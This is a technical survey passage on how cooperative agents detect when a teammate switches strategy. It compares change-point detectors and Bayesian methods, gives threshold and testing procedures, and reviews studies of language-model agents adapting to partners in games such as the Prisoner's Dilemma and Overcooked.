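| Method | Switches detected | Collisions after the switch | Steps at close range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the partner's type | 98.6% | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| No detection | 0% | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| UA-ToM | 97.5% | 2.6 | 4.8 |
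| Knows the time of the switch | 100% | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| LIAM | 97.3% | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| Mamba | 98.5% | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The researchers highlight that UA-ToM spent 4.8 steps at close range, fewer than the control that was given the time of the switch. They attribute this to UA-ToM changing its behaviour gradually, while the control changed course abruptly and briefly entered the danger zone. But an agent that never reacted to the switch spent 5.0 steps at close range, and the standard deviations were around one step. That agent also had slightly fewer collisions than UA-ToM. The 52% reduction had disappeared, and the researchers do not explain why.

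LIAM and Mamba detected almost every switch but did worse than no detection, probably because of how they responded. A badly chosen or badly timed response can bring the arms closer together.

### The same detector in Overcooked

UA-ToM was also tested in Overcooked, where all partners cooperated in the same way for the first 30 to 50 steps before each began acting as a Reliable, Lazy, Saboteur or Erratic partner. The detector's task was therefore to identify when a partner's type became visible, rather than a change from one known type to another.

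UA-ToM did best here too, but only slightly better than the transformer. The table gives each method's average detection rate minus one standard deviation across seeds, which the researchers treat as a rough worst case. They ran two versions of the test in each of two kitchen layouts.

| Method | Cramped Room, version 1 | Cramped Room, version 2 | Asymmetric Advantages, version 1 | Asymmetric Advantages, version 2 |
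|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-ToM | 87% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Transformer | 83% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GRU | 57% | 92% | 86% | 90% |

Removing one component at a time had different effects in the two tasks. With the robot arms, removing the prediction error lowered the F1 score from 0.558 to 0.121, while removing attention lowered it only to 0.412. In Overcooked, removing attention increased the delay from 13.3 to 26.4 steps, while removing the prediction error added only 1.6 steps.

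This pattern makes sense because an arm moves continuously, so a partner that abandons its old goal departs from its predicted path almost at once. In a kitchen, a cook may step aside for many reasons, so one unexpected move is weak evidence and a detector has to combine several. But the researchers measured the F1 score in one task and the delay in the other, and the robot-arm figures come from one seed. The comparison in Overcooked is also incomplete because they did not report the delay without the state-space memory.

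### Did the Bayesian detectors get a fair model?

A Bayesian detector is limited by the probabilities its designer gives it. This is clearer in the hunting game, where exact probabilities were available. ConvCPD's grid contains every factor in the formula for $\Pr(\text{moves} \mid i \to j)$. Given how common each class is, Bayes' rule combines these factors into the best possible answer, so no network that receives the same grid can do better. A Bayesian detector with these likelihoods and a realistic switching rate could also use the whole history instead of the last 20 steps. The Bayesian detector's poor result in this game therefore suggests a poor model, not a weakness of Bayesian detection.

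Ravula and colleagues do not specify the models they gave the segment detector. They blame its poor result on the assumption that each segment has one unchanging distribution, but the method does not require this. Fearnhead and Liu, in *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*, allow a list of candidate models for each segment and need only the probability that each model assigns to any stretch of data. One of their examples fits a separate regression to each segment, so the expected observation changes from step to step within the segment. For a teammate, the list would hold the six types, and the probability of a stretch would be the product of the values in one row of the grid.

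Computing time is not a good reason to prefer the network either. Fearnhead and Liu show that the time per update grows in proportion to the number of steps so far, because the detector stores a running total for each type and each possible start of the segment. Ravula and colleagues overstate this growth as quadratic. In a 100-step game with six types, the last update would revise about 600 stored numbers. An approximate version keeps a limited number of possible starting points, so its time per step stops growing.

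With the robot arms, BOCPD received much less information than its competitors.

| | UA-ToM and the other trained networks | BOCPD |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence during play | The controller's summary of all 48 measurements | The prediction errors of a GRU |
| Knowledge of the four types | Labelled examples of each | None in its statistical model |
| Knowledge of when switches happen | Labelled switches | A fixed chance of 1 in 100 at every step |

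BOCPD was also at a disadvantage because it assumed that a switch was equally likely at every step. The time of the switch was drawn uniformly from steps 30 to 100, so a partner that had not switched before step 90 had a 1 in 11 chance of switching at that step, and after step 100 the chance was zero. A network trained on the same schedule can learn this. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) note this effect in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, where the rule behind a 30-step sequence always changed between steps 10 and 20. A network that received no information about the change could learn this range from its training examples. A detector that has learned such a schedule would probably do worse with a teammate that switches at other times.

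The researchers also report that BOCPD had an F1 score of zero on switches and conclude that its run lengths do not show when a switch happened. A simpler explanation may be that they used the probability of run length zero as the switch signal. That probability would have stayed at the hazard of 0.01 and never raised an alarm. They do not say which signal they used, and BOCPD's 58% detection rate in the main test shows that some version of it did respond to switches.

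That 58% is a good result for such a limited input. Applying a run-length detector to a GRU's prediction errors worked much better than training a GRU to report switches directly, which detected only 33%. BToM's 30% is weak evidence about Bayesian methods in general, since the partners followed scripts rather than planning rationally toward a goal. A fairer test would have given a Bayesian detector the four scripts, with some allowance for noise, and a switching rate that matched the schedule.

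### When training a detector is worthwhile

A Bayesian detector needs a likelihood, which often no one can write down, but a network can be trained using only examples. Li, Fearnhead and colleagues (2022) tested when this helps in *Automatic Change-Point Detection in Time Series via Deep Learning*. They proved that a network with one hidden layer can reproduce the CUSUM test for a change in an average. They then trained networks on simulated sequences of 100 observations to detect whether each contained a change.

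When the noise was independent and normally distributed, as CUSUM assumes, the simple networks and CUSUM made about the same number of errors. When the noise was correlated over time or included extreme values, the networks made fewer errors, even after Li and colleagues tuned CUSUM's threshold on the same training data. The networks needed at most 1,000 training sequences to achieve this.

A harder experiment included changes in the average, the variance or the slope. A statistical test that was given the kind of change in advance classified 90.6% of the sequences correctly when changes were small and 99.2% when they were large. A network trained on 10,000 examples scored 86.6% and 96.7%. A version of the statistical test that had to infer the kind of change scored 88.0% and 92.6%, so the network did better than this version only for large changes.

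Other studies show that networks can learn the Bayesian calculation itself. Dudley and colleagues found that a transformer given only the range of possible change times closely matched exact Bayesian averaging over those times. In Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, small transformers tracked a randomly changing hidden state and gave almost the same probabilities as the exact forward algorithm, the calculation behind fixed share. Mamba could do this too, but the LSTM, an older recurrent network similar to the GRU, could not. This fits the ranking in the robot-arm study, though the GRU there was also the smallest network, with less than half of Mamba's parameters.

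For an ad hoc agent with known types and visible actions, this evidence favours CUSUM or a Bayesian detector with the types' own likelihoods. Neither needs training, and a designer can add a type or change the switching rate at any time. A trained detector is more useful when the likelihoods are unreliable, or when the agent sees only measurements such as joint positions and has no formula for how each type would produce them. The designer can also reduce its false alarms by penalising them more heavily in training, as Li and colleagues suggest.

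Li and colleagues trained their networks to classify complete sequences. An agent can apply such a classifier to a sliding window of recent moves, but they leave open how often it would then raise a false alarm, and the same question applies to ConvCPD. The error rate on separate sequences does not determine the false-alarm rate, because the sliding classifier makes a new decision at every step and consecutive windows share nearly all their data. The agent's designer has to measure the false-alarm rate in full-length episodes without a switch.

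## Choosing settings and testing the agent

Before choosing an update rule or a detector, the designer should find out how quickly a teammate's moves can reveal its type. If identification takes longer than the task, no choice of threshold or window will help.

### Comparing identification time with the task

Simulation with the candidate types is enough for this.

1. For each pair of types with different best responses, the designer simulates a few hundred episodes in which the teammate plays one of the two.
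2. At every step, a program records the logarithm of the move's probability under the true type divided by its probability under the other type. The average of these values is the information per step.
3. Dividing 2.94, the log-odds of a 95% belief, by that average gives a rough identification time.
4. The designer repeats the calculation with the other type as the true one.

In the running example, this gives 2.94/0.339, or 8.7 steps, slightly less than the exact average of 10. With ten equally distinct types, the odds start at 9 to 1 against the true type, so the estimate rises to 15 steps.

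The fourth step matters because the evidence each move provides for telling two strategies apart can depend on which one the teammate is following. For example, a hunter might move north 99% of the time, while a wanderer moves north or south with equal probability. If the teammate is the wanderer, each move provides 1.61 nats of evidence on average, because a single move south nearly rules out the hunter. If the teammate is the hunter, the average is only 0.64 nats.

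An average can also hide slow runs. In the running example, one run in thirteen takes more than 20 steps, so the designer should compare the task's length with the time by which nine in ten simulated runs have finished.

Suppose the right best response earns $b$ per step, a single robust policy earns $r$ with every type, and an agent that is still guessing earns $w$. If identification takes $N$ steps, inference beats the robust policy only in tasks longer than

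$$T = N\,\frac{b - w}{b - r}$$

Suppose the agent earns 1 per step by playing the best response to its teammate, $r = 0.8$ with the robust policy and $w = 0.5$ while it watches. If inference takes $N = 10$ steps, it is worthwhile only when the task length $T$ is more than 25 steps. If the agent plays the robust policy while it watches, then $w = r$, and inference is worthwhile in any task longer than 10 steps. This doesn't work if the teammate reveals its type only when the agent probes. For a teammate that switches, $T$ is the time between switches, and $N$ is the time the agent needs to notice the switch and recognise the new type.

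The gap between $b$ and $r$ deserves as much attention as $N$. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports that a single policy outscored the agent that tracked its partner's type in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where the layout fixes each player's duties.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

A detector makes the team play badly in two ways. After a real switch, the agent keeps its old response until it notices, and after a false alarm, it adopts a wrong one. Let $D$ be the average delay, $F$ the average number of steps between false alarms, $I$ the average number of steps between real switches, and $C$ the number of poor steps that one false alarm causes. The share of steps that the team plays badly is then about

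$$\frac{D}{I} + \frac{C}{F}$$

In the running example, a CUSUM threshold of four net moves detects a switch after 8.2 steps and raises a false alarm every 115 steps, while a threshold of six takes 13.1 steps and raises one every 687. The lower threshold detects each switch 4.9 steps sooner. If each false alarm causes ten poor steps, the lower threshold's extra false alarms add 10 × (1/115 − 1/687), or 0.072, poor steps per step of play. It is therefore better only if the teammate switches more often than once every 4.9/0.072 steps, or about 68.

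The break-even interval between strategy switches is inversely proportional to the number of poor steps a false alarm causes. If a false alarm causes five poor steps, the lower threshold is better when the teammate switches more often than every 135 steps, but if it causes twenty, switches must come more often than every 34 steps.

Near the break-even point, a threshold of five beats both thresholds. The table gives the number of poor steps per 100 when a false alarm causes ten poor steps.

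| Threshold in net moves | Delay | Steps between false alarms | Switch every 50 steps | Switch every 100 steps | Switch every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.2 | 115 | 25.1 | 16.9 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 286 | 24.8 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 13.1 | 687 | 27.7 | 14.6 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 1,626 | 31.9 | 16.2 | 3.7 |

A designer who doesn't know how often the teammate will switch strategies can choose a threshold that always performs nearly as well as the best one. Here that is five, which gives at most 1.9 more poor steps per 100 than the best entry in each column.

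The most important approximation in these figures is that every false alarm loses the agent ten steps. After a false alarm, the agent returns to the right type only when the detector reports a switch back, which takes 8.2 steps on average at a threshold of four and 13.1 at six. Using these averages instead of ten moves the break-even point from 68 steps to about 95.

The delays are also worst-case figures, but actual delays are about a step shorter at both thresholds, so the comparison hardly changes. The formula applies only when switches are far apart compared with the delay. If a false alarm causes fifty poor steps, the break-even point is 14 steps between switches. The agent has barely detected one switch by the time the next arrives, so the result shows only that the lower threshold is a bad idea.

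The calculation treats every poor step alike, which is wrong for a task with choices that can't be undone. In the hunting game, either a late detection or a false alarm just before a capture can lose the whole game, so the designer has to estimate the harm from each by simulating complete games. The same approach works for fixed share and sliding windows, which raise no alarms, if the designer counts the steps on which the agent follows the wrong type, once with switches and once without.

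### Controls for the test

A score for the finished agent means little without scores from other methods on the same task. Mirsky and colleagues complained in 2022 that ad hoc teamwork had no standardised comparison between methods. Shared benchmarks have appeared since, but designers with a new task still have to set up their own comparison.

The upper bound is the reward of an agent that always knows the teammate's current type and plays the same stored responses. The difference between this reward and the tested agent's is the reward lost by having to infer the type. If the informed agent also does badly, the problem is in the stored responses. The bound does not always hold, since in two of Sarratt and Jhala's five mazes an agent that knew the current target took longer than one that used Bayes' rule.

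The baseline for an agent that tracks strategy switches is one that uses ordinary Bayesian updating and ignores them. Ravula and colleagues included this baseline in the hunting game and found that an agent with a poor switch detector did worse than one with no detector. Comparison with a second baseline, the robust policy from the first step of this procedure, shows whether inference helps at all.

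Some episodes should contain no switch, so that the designer can measure the harm false alarms do. These episodes need to be long. If a detector raises no alarm in 1,000 steps, its false-alarm rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as one every 333 steps on average. To estimate the false-alarm rate of the threshold of six to within about 10%, the designer needs around 100 false alarms, which take about 69,000 simulated steps.

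Other episodes need teammates from outside the candidate set. A held-out partner from the same training procedure as the candidates is a mild test, and a partner that someone else wrote is a stricter one. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests new teammates separately from new kitchen layouts. This is worth copying because a low score with a new partner in a new kitchen could come from either change.

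Every agent should face the same starting positions and switch times, so that luck affects them all equally. For agents that learn, the designer should repeat training with several random seeds and report both the average and the worst result. The worst-to-best ratio in *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* cannot replace these two results, because a detector that caught 30% of switches every time would get a perfect score.

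Performance on the hardest change between types matters as well as the average, because a real partner might make that change most often. For every detector in that study, the hardest change to detect was from Helper to Competitor, since both approach the object in similar ways. An average over all twelve possible changes hides this difficulty.

### Scoring reward and detection separately

An agent can detect strategy changes while its team performs badly. In the longer robot-arm test, LIAM detected nearly every switch, yet its arm spent far more time at close range than one that never reacted. A tester therefore needs to measure both detection and team performance. Detection also needs a fixed scoring rule that counts alarms before a switch as false and undetected switches as misses, because choosing a three-step rather than a five-step limit completely changed the robot-arm ranking.

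*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt without changing their weights, points out that two agents can have similar average rewards even though one recovers at once from a change and the other fails badly after it. Suppose one agent heads for the wrong prey on every tenth step, and another does so only for the ten steps after a switch. Over 100 steps with one switch, both lose ten steps. The first probably needs a less sensitive detector and the second a more sensitive one.

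*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) recommends separately measuring performance before the change, the drop just after it, the time to recover, and what happens when an old situation returns. It also recommends measuring dynamic regret, which for an ad hoc agent is the reward lost relative to an agent that always plays the best response to the teammate's current type.

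The survey describes another check that suits any agent whose belief is hard to inspect. The tester presents the same situation after two different histories and compares the agent's choices. In the running example, the agent should head north after ten moves from a North teammate and south after ten from a South teammate. In a harder version, the history has 30 moves from a North teammate followed by ten from a South teammate, and the agent should still head south.

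### Four failures and their remedies

To diagnose a failure, the designer needs a log of the belief in each type, the probability each type assigned to each move, every reported strategy change, the agent's current response and the reward.

| Failure | Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow recovery | After a switch, the belief in the old type stays near 100% while that type predicts badly | The update never discounts old evidence, or the threshold is too high | Add fixed share or a window, reset after each report, or lower the threshold |
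| Constant flipping between types | Many reports, back and forth between the same types | The detector is too sensitive, or no type fits | Raise the threshold or lower the share; if no type predicts well, add types |
| Confident belief in a wrong type | Belief above 95%, but the moves are less probable than that type would make them | The true type is missing, or a type's parameters are wrong | Run the test for misfit, play the safe policy, and add or relearn types |
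| Belief that never settles | No type stays above 95%, even with a fixed teammate | The types predict the same moves, or the share is too large | Merge types with the same best response, probe, or lower the share |

Two of these rows list causes that need opposite or unrelated remedies, and the designer can use the logs to tell them apart. For slow recovery, the designer can plot recovery time against how long the teammate had kept its old type. Recovery time rises with that duration under Bayes' rule without forgetting, but stays about the same if the CUSUM threshold is too high.

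If the agent's reports keep flipping between strategies, the gaps between them help identify the cause. With a threshold of four in the running example, false alarms produce gaps that alternate between about 115 and 8 steps, while a wanderer produces gaps of about 20 steps. Raising the threshold fixes the false alarms but only slows the flipping caused by a wanderer.

A belief that never settles can be harmless if the leading types have the same best response, because the agent is already playing it. But if a large share caps the belief below the level the agent requires before acting, the agent will wait forever.

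### Language-model agents when the partner switches

A language model that plays from a transcript has no threshold to tune, so a tester can only change its input and observe its play. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested such agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each round, a player earns 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The models first played 240 classical strategies. In a further experiment, the partner switched strategies partway through the game. Ten people also played against a fixed partner, a partner that switched once, and the best model.

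| Player and partner | Rounds to recover | Cooperation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, partner switches once | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 |
| Human, partner switches once | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 |
| Language model, fixed partner | 2.1 | 81.4% | 4.25 |
| Human, fixed partner | 3.2 | 78.5% | 4.12 |

On these figures, the model recovered almost two rounds sooner than people did. The study is weak evidence for this because it had ten participants, its main text names no models, and its abstract describes the models as rivalling or surpassing human adaptability while its introduction describes them as worse than humans at adapting.

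The table also has problems. It gives a recovery time for partners that never switched. A player that cooperates in 66.8% of rounds can earn at most 0.668 × 3 + 0.332 × 5 = 3.66 per round, so the cooperation rate and the payoff of 4.01 cannot come from the same rounds. Singh and colleagues also conclude that people cooperated more than the model after the switch, but in their table the model cooperated more.

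*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer test, though with a small model, Qwen3-8B. The method prompts the model to rate its partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits, such as trustworthiness and reliability, and to give evidence for each rating. The model rereads this profile before it acts. The profiles helped a great deal when partners were stable. In the Stag Hunt, payoffs fell 65% short of the best possible without the profiles and 15% short with them.

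The researchers then had a scripted partner reverse its traits at round 25 of 50, for example from cooperative to uncooperative. The table gives F1 scores for recognising this partner's traits and those of stable partners.

| Game and trait | Stable partner, no profile | Stable partner, profile | After the reversal, no profile | After the reversal, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, competence | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
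| Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Stag Hunt, competence | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Stag Hunt, cooperation | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the profile still helped after the reversal, but in the Stag Hunt it made the model worse at recognising competence and at choosing the best action. After a partner turned uncooperative, the model often kept proposing Stag for several rounds and justified this with evidence from before the change.

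This is slow recovery, and the prompt encourages it by instructing the model to rate dominant patterns rather than isolated events. Abdurahman and colleagues suggest giving recent rounds more weight, shortening the history or prompting the model to look for changes, but they did not test any of these.

Simple statistical methods give a baseline for such a test. Suppose a partner cooperates in 85% of rounds before the reversal and 15% after it. Ordinary Bayesian updating would need about 25 rounds to return to even odds, which is all that remain in the game. CUSUM with a threshold of three net moves would detect the change after about 4 rounds, with a false alarm about every 310 rounds. A language model that takes much longer than 4 rounds is not using all the available evidence.

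### Separating inference from its use

A language model that responds badly to a partner may have misread the partner or may have failed to act on a correct reading. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) distinguished these two failures in a game of hide-and-seek against opponents that adapted continuously by known rules. A simulator held each opponent's exact beliefs and action probabilities, so the researchers could score the models' payoffs, forecasts and reported beliefs separately.

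Payoff was a poor guide to the quality of inference. Training on recorded games raised Qwen2.5-7B's payoff, as both hider and seeker, against the opponent it had trained on. Its forecasts of that kind of opponent also improved but remained less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%.

When GPT-5.4 received the opponent's true beliefs, it chose the best action in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7%. It had more trouble inferring those beliefs from play. Asking it to report the opponent's belief before forecasting did not reliably improve the forecasts, and the reported beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess.

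Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that open-weight models were weak both at inferring hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy, and at acting on what they inferred. They trained simple classifiers to read the models' estimates of these facts from their internal activity. These estimates were usually more accurate than what the models stated when asked, so a tester who only asks a model about its partner may underrate how well it has inferred the partner's strategy. But the internal estimates overweighted the first and latest rounds and drifted away from Bayesian updating as play went on. Acting optimally on these estimates would still have raised the payoff in about 95% of games.

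The two studies differ on whether it helps to calculate the belief outside the model and put it in the prompt. Correct beliefs in the prompt helped GPT-5.4. The open-weight models did not play consistently better when Sobotka and colleagues gave them their own decoded beliefs, perhaps because those were less accurate. If the likelihoods for each teammate type are known, a designer can run the Bayesian update in ordinary code and test the model with and without the result.

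Most of this evidence concerns opponents that follow one strategy or adapt gradually. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compared people and language models against two bots with different fixed rules. People changed their play to suit the bot, increasing the frequency of one habit by more than 20 percentage points, while the models barely changed theirs and lost to one of the bots. It therefore makes sense to test an agent with several fixed partners before testing it with one that switches strategy, because a model that plays the same way with every partner has no other way of playing to adopt when a partner changes.

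Tests also need to control for the agent's memory. *NestRL* paired GPT-6.1 with adaptive partners in Overcooked, gave it summaries of its earlier episodes with the current partner, and cleared its memory before each new partner. Without that reset, a tester could mistake the effect of memories of the previous partner for a failure to recognise the new one.
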